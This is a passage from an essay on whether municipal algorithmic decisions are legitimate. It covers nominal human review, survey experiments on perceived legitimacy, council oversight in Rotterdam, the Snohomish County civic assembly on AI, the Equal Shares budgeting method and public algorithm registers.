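A check that catches few mistakes might still be worth having if it gives the public someone to hold responsible. But Elish warns that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so shielding the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. They reacted wrongly, and much of the blame fell on them rather than on a design that returned control to them in those conditions.

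Green describes a municipal case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, as did the police chief, who told a television programme, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who had investigated badly. But the department had introduced the system despite public opposition, and the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

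Even a weak check has some benefits. It gives a refused applicant a named person to write to. Officials may also take more care if they expect to answer for the result, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which such accountability reduced automation bias. If reviewers record what they change and why, a manager may notice that a software update has gone wrong. But each of these benefits depends on reviewers reading at least some of the files and managers acting on what the reviewers find.

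Without that, a nominal check can make accountability harder. It let Gothenburg tell the court that people, rather than software, had placed the pupils.

It is fair to blame officials only for what they could have done differently. The housing officer should answer for failing to open a file when there was time to read it. The head of housing should answer for giving one officer 200 letters a week, and councillors can question that workload without understanding the program.

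## Do residents see decisions made with a human as more legitimate?

A human check that catches few mistakes could still be useful to a council if residents accept decisions more readily when a person takes part in them. Researchers usually measure this acceptance, called perceived legitimacy, with vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imaginary decision. Some participants read that politicians made the decision and others that an algorithm did, then all of them rate it. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear difference in the ratings must come from the wording.

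In most of these experiments, people dislike decisions that software makes alone. They see much less difference between a person who decides alone and a person who decides with a computer's advice. For routine permits, they care more about accuracy, cost and the chance to appeal.

### Budgets, wind turbines and ideology

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested a clearly political decision, the EU's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 volunteers from a German research panel read a short text about the budget and saw the same chart of how the EU spends it. Depending on the version, EU politicians decided the budget, an algorithm decided it alone, or an algorithm proposed it and the politicians passed it.

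Participants answered on five-point scales. The questions on input legitimacy included whether people like them could influence the decision, and those on throughput legitimacy covered whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. The two measures of output legitimacy were whether the process would achieve the EU's goals and whether participants accepted the decision. The table shows how far the ratings differed from those for politicians alone.

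| Measure | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Expected achievement of goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The algorithm on its own did worse on every measure. When politicians had the last word, only input legitimacy was significantly lower than for politicians alone. Participants may also have seen small differences between these two arrangements on the other measures, which an experiment with about 185 people in each group can easily miss.

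The algorithm did worst on results, where Starke and Lünich had expected it to do well. The budget was identical in every version, so people seem to judge a result partly by who produced it. Humans had an advantage in input legitimacy, but politicians alone scored only 1.90 out of 5 on that measure, which suggests that participants felt they had little say in the budget whoever decided it.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a later experiment on where to build wind turbines, a question closer to local government. The researchers surveyed 1,205 people in Germany in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites, using data that included how well local people accepted wind power. In the other, a council of citizens did. Officials at the regional authority made the final decision in both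 versions.

The citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher for input legitimacy on a scale of 1 to 5. There was no detectable difference in how fair the process seemed, how well people expected it to work or whether they agreed with the decision. Half of the participants also read a minister's warning that energy could be used as a weapon, but it did not significantly change the ratings.

These results are weaker evidence about humans and machines in general than they seem, because they compare AI with a citizens' council, an unusually participatory arrangement. Lünich and colleagues think the gap might be smaller if officials did the planning in the ordinary way. The gap is already surprisingly small, given that a citizens' council is meant to give residents a say.

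Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in the UK how much influence AI should have on public decisions. In three studies, participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise them rather than decide. They thought AI, like human experts, contributed to legitimacy mainly through results. They also considered it more suitable for decisions that were not very ideological. This fits the argument that algorithms have no ground truth to learn from when people disagree about goals, though participants may simply have distrusted AI more on subjects they felt strongly about.

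Some local officials make a similar distinction. Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages, for *What Municipalities Really Want*. The leaders were moderately comfortable using AI to provide information and access to services, but much less comfortable using it in democratic processes.

### Parking permits and visas

For routine decisions, the most detailed evidence comes from *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023). It reports a conjoint experiment, in which participants see two versions of a system side by side, each with a list of features, and must choose one. For example, the first may cost £10 per application, get 80 per cent of decisions right and allow no appeal, while the second costs £50, gets 99 per cent right and allows appeals. If someone picks the second,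 researchers can't tell from that one choice whether accuracy or appeals mattered to them. But a computer sets each feature at random, independently of the others, so the effects of the other features average out over thousands of choices. The researchers can then calculate how much more often people choose a system that has a particular feature.

In December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK compared five pairs of systems for work visas and five pairs for local parking permits. Some participants considered parking permits that the council issued according to where people lived, with little staff discretion. The others considered permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, with a lot of staff discretion. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature of a system changed the chance that people would choose it.

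| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking permits by location | Parking permits by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Staff make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement had the smallest or nearly the smallest effect in every column. For parking permits, neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard. Involving staff also did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy, and hardly changed how fair people thought the system was. The right to appeal mattered several times as much as human involvement. This supports the arrangement in Utrecht and Haarlem, where software handles permit applications and employees deal with objections.

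Horvath and colleagues conclude that people preferred to limit human involvement to 25 per cent when permits depended on need, but the evidence for this is thin. Giving staff a 25 per cent share raised the chance that people chose a system by 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the larger shares, and even the 4-point increase is significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1).

The experiment may also understate how much people care about having a human decide. Every version said that an administrator processed the application, even when the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision, and no version let a person decide alone. It is unclear what making 75 per cent of a decision would involve, since an official can either change the result or not. The importance of each feature also depends on the range of values the researchers chose. A difference between £10 and £12 would presumably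 have mattered much less than one between £10 and £100.

Preferences on visa decisions also varied with how participants liked to deal with government. Those who preferred to deal with officials in person or by phone chose visa systems 47 per cent of the time when staff made none of the decision, and 54 per cent when staff made three-quarters of it. Those who preferred a smartphone app showed no such preference. The two groups did not differ significantly on parking.

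Other research on routine services has produced similar findings. A survey experiment in the dissertation *Understanding Digital Government Transformation* suggests that people judge online public services, and the legitimacy of the organisation behind them, mainly by how well the service is designed and performs. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment in which people trusted government chatbots more for simple, structured services. A council that wants residents to accept automated parking permits would therefore do better to correct errors and keep the fee low than to have an officer approve each application.

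### Child protection and social housing

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports Finnish experiments on automated decision-making in child protection. The researchers surveyed 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens, varying how transparent the algorithm was and whether a person had discretion over the decision. Transparency and human discretion both increased perceived legitimacy, with larger effects on administrators than on citizens.

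The researchers had partly expected the opposite. In *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference abstract about the citizen survey, they predicted that the public would value openness about the algorithm more than civil servants did and might be more reluctant to let an algorithm decide. If the published result also holds outside Finland, officials who assume residents share their feelings will overestimate how much a human decision-maker reassures residents.

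In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 participants used a self-service kiosk, instead of reading about one, to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. The kiosk appeared intelligent, but a hidden person controlled it. Each participant dealt with AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human with AI advice.

Neither the arrangement nor the task had a statistically significant effect in the kiosk study. But with about 14 people per arrangement, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference between arrangements, roughly one standard deviation. The largest effect in the EU budget experiment was about half that size, so the kiosk study could easily have missed an effect that other researchers would consider important.

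In interviews, participants valued human involvement but wanted the oversight to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted to talk to someone before the decision, so that they could explain their circumstances, and again afterwards, to make it easier to appeal. An officer who signs 200 refusals a week would not have either conversation with them.

Human officials have well-known biases, so it is not obvious why involving one should make a decision seem more legitimate. Research.fi's *Algorithmic Governance*, a description of a research project, presents this as a puzzle that needs a theory. One possible answer comes from *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020), which reports on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but rigid, and largely incapable of subjective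 or morally complex judgements. They missed what the paper calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system.

If the decision in the housing example were negotiable, an officer could count the years before the woman left to nurse her mother. But an officer who bends the rules for a deserving applicant may also bend them for a friend, which is why Forth prefers written rules. People may want officers to be flexible in their own cases but to apply the rules strictly to everyone else.

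A good explanation may provide some of the same reassurance. *Explaining why the computer says no* reports experiments involving a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than giving access to the algorithm did, and some of this trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the two cases, so a council could not assume that an explanation that reassured visa applicants would also reassure people suspected of fraud.

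### The people who depend on the decision

Most surveys ask the general public about services that only some people use. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, compared people claiming benefits with people who were not. They surveyed 987 Americans in February 2022 and 1,462 people in the UK that September. Participants were asked whether a welfare application should be handled by a public servant or by an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly refused more applicants. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

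On average, the Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved, and the British participants accepted 5 points more. When speed and accuracy were equal, the British still slightly preferred the public servant, with an average score of 45.4 out of 100.

Benefit claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to guess how the other group would answer. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, although the British participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. When claimants guessed non-claimants' willingness, they were out by 4.8 points in the US and 0.9 in the UK, so the claim that claimants understand other people better than other people understand them rests mainly on the British data.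 The researchers found no credible evidence that having claimed benefits before, or knowing a claimant, improved the guesses.

In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Officials could therefore be wrong to assume that people waiting for money care most about quick decisions.

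A council could easily overlook differences of this size. Suppose a fifth of its residents claim benefits and give an average answer of 44, while the others average 50. The overall average is 48.8, which is close to the majority's view and gives almost no indication of the claimants' view. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), an announcement of the study, mentions Amsterdam's Smart Check as an example of the dilemma. The comparison fits because the advisory council that included benefit recipients opposed the plan.

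Telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no significant effect on their preferences. This seems to contradict the parking permit experiment, in which appeals mattered a great deal. The difference may be due to the method, since people who see two systems side by side will notice that one allows no appeal. The welfare studies also never included an AI program that made fewer wrongful refusals than public servants, so they cannot show whether claimants would accept a more accurate one.

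### How the results might differ in a real town

A vignette can mention a human decision-maker without saying whether that person reads the file. Participants in the EU budget experiment may have imagined politicians debating the algorithm's proposal line by line. If so, they were approving of real oversight, and a council that introduced a nominal check should not expect the same reaction once residents learned how it worked.

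Imaginary decisions also have no effect on participants' lives. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which 50 per cent of Germans accepted wind farms on land in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. People might likewise rate an algorithm for choosing sites differently if it chose the field behind their house.

Few of the experiments concern a municipality. Sanchez Velez (2025), in *Legit or Not?*, a student thesis on Dutch local government, used vignettes with 164 people to test whether task complexity and human involvement affect perceived legitimacy. Swiss researchers have studied municipal budgeting. Most of the larger samples are national, and attitudes vary between countries. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 poll in which 43 per cent of people in the Netherlands, but only 19 per cent in Portugal, supported letting AI make important decisions about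 running their country. Trust in government probably matters too. In *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, researchers interviewed 20 people about a prototype welfare service and found that high trust in government and the presence of a human in the loop helped to explain their generally positive attitude.

Much of the fieldwork also took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when fewer people had used AI for anything important. Familiarity could change opinions in either direction. In a Norwegian experiment, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, people became more supportive overall after learning about and discussing specific uses. But the Dutch civil servants who had to choose a teacher to dismiss, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, trusted an algorithm less than they trusted consultants. A council should therefore be wary of relying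 on a survey from 2019 or from just after a scandal.

Whether people get the result they want may matter more than who decides. In the wind turbine experiment, people who liked wind power gave much higher ratings. On a standardised scale, the association was 0.41 for the fairness of the process, 0.60 for its expected results and 0.63 for agreement with the decision. The largest effect of replacing the AI system with a citizens' council was 0.12. The researchers could not assign attitudes to wind power at random, and people who like turbines would be expected to agree with a decision to build them. But their higher ratings for fairness suggest that people find it difficult to judge a procedure separately from its result.

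A council could learn more by choosing at random which applicants an officer telephones before the decision, then asking all applicants how legitimate they found it. It could analyse the answers separately for approved and refused applicants. If the call made a large difference to refused applicants but none to approved ones, the council could concentrate its officers' time on applicants who were likely to be refused.

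### Can acceptance give a council the right to decide?

Suppose 80 per cent of residents think it is acceptable for the town to refuse housing applications based on a program's result and an officer's signature. This would be good evidence that residents see the process as legitimate, but it would not show that the council ever approved the supplier's rule that an absence of more than 90 days restarts the count. Residents may assume that the council approved the rule and that the officer read the file. Many would probably change their answer if they learned otherwise.

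A survey can therefore show what people believe about the town's right to decide, but not whether they are correct. If belief were enough, the town could gain the right to refuse applicants by making its letters look more personal. It also matters whose opinion the survey records. The 80 per cent might be mostly homeowners who will never apply, while those who need social housing reject the procedure.

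Some scholars define legitimacy partly by what people believe. Starke and Lünich quote the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who regarded government as legitimate to the extent that its subjects consider it "proper and deserving of support". Similarly, *Who is the fairest of them all?* argues that automated decisions cannot be called legitimate without citizens' recognition, because citizens have to live with these decisions and accept their authority.

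Two strong arguments support this view, one practical and one democratic. Horvath and colleagues point out that people who lack confidence in a procedure may not use the service or obey its decisions, and a council can hardly govern if nobody obeys it. The democratic argument is that a philosopher or judge who calls an arrangement legitimate when nearly all the residents reject it seems to be overruling the people who give the council its authority.

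But Gurr's book was about why people rebel, so it made sense to study beliefs, which influence behaviour whether or not they are true. Whether a town may enforce a refusal is a different question. The democratic argument shows at most that acceptance is necessary for legitimacy, not that it is sufficient.

The British political theorist David Beetham proposed a position between the two in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, rather than simply because they believe it is legitimate. Surveys and interviews are therefore important for finding out what standards residents hold, but somebody still has to check whether the council meets them. If residents think an officer should consider an applicant's circumstances before refusing housing, the council has to look at what its officers do with the files. A refusal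 letter that an officer signed without reading would not meet that standard, even if most recipients found the signature reassuring.

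## Can legitimacy come from the people who set the algorithm's goals?

Before an officer opens the file in the housing example, other people have decided that five years' residence matters, that a program will count the years, and that 90 days away restart the count. There is a case for putting human judgement mainly into those earlier decisions, because checks on single cases often catch few mistakes. People would decide whether to use an algorithm and choose the goals and thresholds, and software would apply their choices to everyone. An hour's debate about the 90-day setting would affect every applicant who has ever moved away, while an officer can sign 20 letters in that time.

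*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, starts from one of these earlier decisions, whether to deploy a system at all. It treats legitimacy as the question of whether deployment is fair, which is separate from whether the system treats groups equally. Wenzelburger and König, who would keep algorithms out of goal-setting, have since looked at front-line decisions. They propose closing a "legitimacy gap" by involving the people with a stake in the system, according to the University of Kaiserslautern's *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector*. In a municipality, those people are mainly the elected council and the residents.

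### Eight years of council meetings in Rotterdam

Councils seldom debate these choices. Rotterdam's council met 150 times between 2016 and 2023 and had good reason to discuss the model that scored the city's welfare recipients. Researchers searched the agendas and minutes by computer and read a selection closely. In four of the eight years, the search found no mention of data-driven tools for work and income. The subject came up only after a scandal or a critical report, and even then the full council mostly discussed systems that others had built, such as the one behind the childcare benefits scandal, and left Rotterdam's own model to its committees.

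One reason is how Dutch local government divides the work. The council sets policy and scrutinises, while the mayor and aldermen carry the policy out, and people usually see software as part of carrying it out. Councillors and aldermen also said that they lacked the time and knowledge to question these tools. Responsibility was also split between one alderman who answered for computer systems and others who answered for the services that used them. In 2017 the alderman for computer systems told the council, "I am not responsible for whether a benefit is paid correctly".

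The researchers call another obstacle "content chopping". In 2021 the city's internal auditors asked for more openness about the welfare model. The alderman referred the council to one note on how the model worked, another on how staff re-examined recipients, and a letter on treating recipients more humanely. The researchers could not find the letter. The first note alone would have taught a councillor some of the mathematics, but they needed all three documents to ask whether the model's mistakes were acceptable.

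Something similar happened when two data analysts explained the model to a committee. They used a table of 12 apples, some fit only for applesauce, to show how a few rules could sort them. This is a good way to teach decision trees, and one analyst admitted that none of the rules was flawless. But the analyst did not explain what a sorting error would mean for a welfare recipient called in for questioning.

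More debate does not always make a system fairer. In Rotterdam, politicians helped to introduce prejudice and later helped to remove it. In 2018 the city council discussed a claim, made in a motion, that 20 to 30 per cent of Turkish Dutch welfare recipients were hiding assets abroad. The figure came from a foreign commercial agency, and more reliable Dutch research did not support it. Councillors criticised the claim, and the alderman warned against basing policy on headlines. A year later the city nevertheless planned an experiment that selected people for investigation partly by whether they were born outside the Netherlands. It dropped that criterion after the Socialist Party attacked the experiment as discriminatory.

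These papers record only formal meetings in one city, Rotterdam, so they leave out informal conversations between councillors and aldermen. But Amsterdam's councillors also learned of Smart Check late, which suggests that Rotterdam is not an exception.

### What a council could vote on

The broadest option is a policy for all systems. The elected supervisors of Los Angeles County approved one on 17 November 2026 (MyNewsLA, *LA County Supervisors Approve AI Policy*, 2026). It sets standards and responsibilities for AI that the county develops, buys or uses through someone else's platform. Covering bought systems is important because the supplier in the housing example made the choice that nobody had authorised.

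A council could hold a separate vote on how many innocent people a welfare model may flag for investigation, since a general policy will not settle this. Few councillors could interpret a technical threshold such as Smart Check's 0.56, so they could vote instead on how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed error. If they consider it twice as bad, the threshold formula gives 2/(2 + 1), so staff should flag an application only when the probability of an error is above two-thirds. Staff would then have to make sure that the model's scores matched actual error rates among new applicants, and report how many people they had wrongly flagged.

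The same vote could set the tool's purpose, the facts about people that the tool may not use, the groups across which staff must compare its mistakes, and a date on which permission lapses unless the council renews it. No council could do this for every spreadsheet, so it would have to reserve its votes, as in Green's proposal, for important tools, such as those that can cause someone to lose money, a home or a school place.

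Councillors can set an algorithm's goals without understanding AI in detail, though their lack of knowledge is an obvious objection. Jared Mead, a council member in Snohomish County, Washington, said of the use of AI in government, "I don't think most elected officials, including myself, have even close to an idea" (quoted in Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). But councillors also vote on flood defences without being engineers. They need to know what each option would do to residents, and only rarely how the model calculates it.

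That reply works only if somebody explains the options fairly. The officials who want the tool are usually the ones who explain it, and an association of Dutch municipalities has found that some civil servants hold information back for fear that politicians will stop a data project. After criticism from its audit office, Rotterdam appointed an algorithm expert and an outside advisory board in 2022. But the board reports to the city's executive, so it does little for a councillor who distrusts the executive's account. An adviser who works for the council would help more.

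### Where a vote is not enough

Even if elected politicians in Gothenburg had debated the distance rule and approved it unanimously, the software would still have sent children across the river, because the code did not match the rule.

In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) identify six threats across all three types of legitimacy (input, throughput and output). They argue for a "calibrated" institutional response that combines several arrangements, because none is enough alone. These range from legal rules and citizen participation to closer monitoring of the systems.

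The remedy has to match the kind of legitimacy under threat. In Boston, where families had too little say in the optimiser's objectives, more testing would not have improved input legitimacy. In Gothenburg, where throughput legitimacy suffered, a duty to hand over the code would have helped more than another public meeting. Smart Check's wrongful flags were an output problem that only measurement could reveal.

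The earlier article *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* (Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens, 2021) lists concerns ranging from discrimination to damage to the separation of powers. The second concern applies to local government too. If the executive buys a program and accepts settings that fill in what the council's rule left open, it has in effect written part of the rule.

### Twenty-nine residents of Snohomish County

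Residents can also take part directly. In 2026 Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 inhabitants and includes part of the Seattle area, asked a civic assembly how the county should use AI. A civic assembly is a group of residents, drawn by lot like a jury, who hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations.

The organiser, a non-profit called Civic Genius, posted 15,000 invitations to random addresses. It then used a selection tool to draw a representative group from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that staff delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 for about 40 hours' work. Of the 40 chosen, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations.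 (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of a later discussion, gives the number as 40.)

The assembly met over three weekends in May and June. A recommendation needed 80 per cent support in an anonymous vote, and 35 of more than 50 passed. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. The assembly also recommended regular audits, clear notice when a resident is dealing with AI, and a "human oversight board" of experts, residents and county employees. Sanford (2026) reports in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* that 79 per cent supported a proposal that AI should be a tool for employees and not replace whole departments. If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short.

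Sanford reports that members also disagreed about whether to set an error limit at 15 or 5 per cent. The public, rather than programmers, ought to make this kind of choice, but such a limit is easy to word badly. If 5 per cent of welfare applications contain a mistake, a program that never flags anyone is wrong about only those 5 per cent, so it meets the stricter limit without catching a single mistake. Residents would need an adviser to point this out, and then separate limits for missed mistakes and for correct applications that are wrongly flagged.

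The assembly recommended that humans always make the final decision, and did not accept that human judgement belongs mainly at the start. A narrower recommendation is that an employee should verify any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal. This would be easier to carry out well because it concentrates staff time on refusals, as does the Dutch software that can approve applications but never refuse them.

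### Who listens to an assembly?

The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), a local editorial, expected the council to explain which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why. The members presented their report on 8 July 2026. According to the headline of Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026), the council then recognised their work, which does not commit it to anything. Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt everything but that filing the report away would be a disappointment. New America's announcement for November describes what the assembly approved and mentions no law that followed.

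A council can reasonably defend rejecting some of the proposals because, unlike the 29 members, it was elected and can be voted out. But if it may ignore the whole report without responding, the members have given up three weekends for very little. If the council had to answer each recommendation in writing, elected people would still make the final decision, and residents could see how they had made it. Amsterdam has a weaker requirement, under which its executive must explicitly weigh the advice of the successor to the Participation Council.

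Participation can also go wrong before anyone votes. Some members wanted to discuss the environmental cost of AI, and Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering them back to the set question. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, which the organisers put in an appendix. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for county staff without hearing from them. One invited expert ran a public procurement company that supported *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, which praises the assembly. These examples show how much depends on who sets the question and chooses the speakers, though they don't prove that anyone manipulated the result.

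Random selection still has an advantage over an open meeting, where the people with the most time and the strongest feelings do most of the talking. It cannot remove self-selection entirely, because residents had to answer the letter.

### Accepting a decision one has lost

When a council closes one of two libraries, the people who used that library have to live with the result. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether this willingness grows when people hear from one another.

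The researchers recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants. About half had first given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system. Independently of whether they had been interviewed, about half saw a display of the interviewees, arranged by how much a language model predicted each would support the proposal, based on their interview. The display let participants read the interviewees' stories and listen to clips of their voices. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

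Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decision better (by 0.77). They were also more willing to abide by the outcome (by 0.34), though this result is less certain (p = 0.06). Their views on the policies hardly changed. So the display seems to have helped people accept a defeat without persuading them that they had been wrong, which is what losers' consent requires.

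Being interviewed made people feel more heard, but it also reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more and so took defeat harder. A council that invites residents to tell their stories should expect some of them to be angrier if it decides against them.

The vote results were fictitious, and the researchers chose which profiles to show so that the display matched them. Someone who favoured a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real" until hearing their own recording among the others persuaded them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the selection was not representative. The deception was necessary for the experiment, and the study had ethical approval, but the display increased trust in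 a process that did not deserve it. A council could use the same design to explain an honest vote or to make a decision it had already taken look popular, and residents might not be able to tell which.

### An algorithm that counts residents' votes

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a municipality's money. The usual way to turn the ballots into a list of funded projects is to rank the projects by votes and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Researchers call this the greedy method.

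The computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron proposed an alternative in 2020, now known as the Method of Equal Shares. It gives every voter an equal, imaginary share of the budget, which can go only to projects that the voter supports. In a common version, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Divide the budget by the number of voters.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough left between them to pay the full cost.
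3. Fund the one with the most supporters, and split its cost equally among them.
4. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

(If some supporters cannot pay an equal part, they pay what they have left and the others pay more. The project then counts as having fewer supporters.)

Suppose 1,000 residents vote on how to spend €100,000, so each has €100. In the east of the town, 600 people vote for a cycle path, and 550 of those also vote for a playground. In the west, 400 people vote only for a community garden.

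| Project | Cost | Votes | Ranking by votes | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle path | €48,000 | 600 | Funded | Funded |
| Playground | €45,000 | 550 | Funded | Not funded |
| Community garden | €36,000 | 400 | Not funded | Funded |

Ranking by votes funds the cycle path and the playground for €93,000. The remaining €7,000 is too little for the garden, so 400 people get nothing they voted for.

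Equal Shares also starts with the cycle path. Its 600 supporters pay €80 each and keep €20. The 550 who want the playground then have 550 × €20 = €11,000 between them, far short of the €45,000 it costs. The garden's 400 supporters still have €40,000, so they pay €90 each and the garden goes ahead. The two projects cost €84,000, and every voter gets one they supported. The remaining €16,000 cannot pay for the playground, so the town needs another rule for leftover money, such as carrying it over to the next year.

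Anyone with the ballots can repeat this calculation on paper, so the method is procedurally objective, but it is not value-free. Ranking by votes satisfies 1,150 votes and Equal Shares only 1,000. A supporter of ranking by votes could say that the town should do what most people want, and a supporter of Equal Shares could reply that 40 per cent of voters should not pay for everyone else's projects and get nothing. The ballots cannot show who is right, because they record opinions about projects, not about how to combine votes.

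Voting on the rule would not solve the problem either. If residents chose it after seeing the table, the 550 people who would get both projects could outvote the 400 who would get none. The town should therefore choose the rule before anyone knows who will benefit. Even then, it has other choices to make, including who may propose a project and whether to rank affordable projects by number of supporters, as here, or by cost per supporter, which favours cheap ones.

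Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used Equal Shares in 2023. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* (Fricker, Wellings and Zai, 2024) draws on four Swiss studies of how residents judged budget decisions. In routine budgeting with traditional voting, people judged input, throughput and output legitimacy together. In participatory budgeting they judged each one separately, which suggests they were thinking harder about the process. Perceived fairness mattered in both. People saw Equal Shares as fairer than the greedy method, and it increased representation, but a fair process could not fully make up for a disappointing result.

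### What a public register can do

Residents cannot argue about an algorithm they do not know exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. An entry typically describes what a system is for, which data it uses, who is responsible for it and what part people play. A councillor can use these entries to ask why Utrecht automates parking permits and another city does not. A careful reader may also spot a contradiction like the one in Utrecht's entry.

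But the municipality writes the entry itself, and it may leave a system out, either from caution or because nobody thought of an old program as an algorithm. An entry also doesn't show whether the software works as described. Gothenburg could have written, in good faith, that its system placed children by distance. In the housing example, "checks that the applicant has lived in the municipality for five years" would be accurate but would not reveal the 90-day setting.

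Registers would be more useful for democratic control if each entry listed the settings that can change a result and the date on which the council or a named official approved them. This would be a public version of the audit trail that Lazar proposes. Councillors could start by asking about entries with no recorded approval. The refusal letter matters more to an individual than the register, because few people refused a flat will look for the register. The letter should therefore mention the program and link to its entry.

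### A properly adopted rule can still be unfair

Suppose an assembly of residents had considered the five-year rule, the council had voted for it and for the 90-day limit, and the town had published both in a public register. The program would still refuse the woman who spent eight months nursing her mother. The people who set the limit may have been thinking of applicants who had really moved away, and nobody raised the case of a carer. Individual justice still requires someone who can hear from her and make an exception.

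It is less clear what to do when voters considered people like the applicant and decided against them anyway. A majority of homeowners could knowingly choose a rule that keeps newcomers off the housing list. The vote gives the town some authority to apply the rule, but not to break equality law or ignore basic rights. The applicant would need to challenge the rule in court. An officer should not quietly overrule the council, but can report the problem.

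A council can also learn from exceptions how its rule works in practice. If officers made 40 exceptions in a year and 30 of them were for people caring for relatives, the council could add carers to the rule, and the program could then approve most of them without a special request. Officers would still have to consider cases like the other ten one by one, along with any nobody has foreseen.
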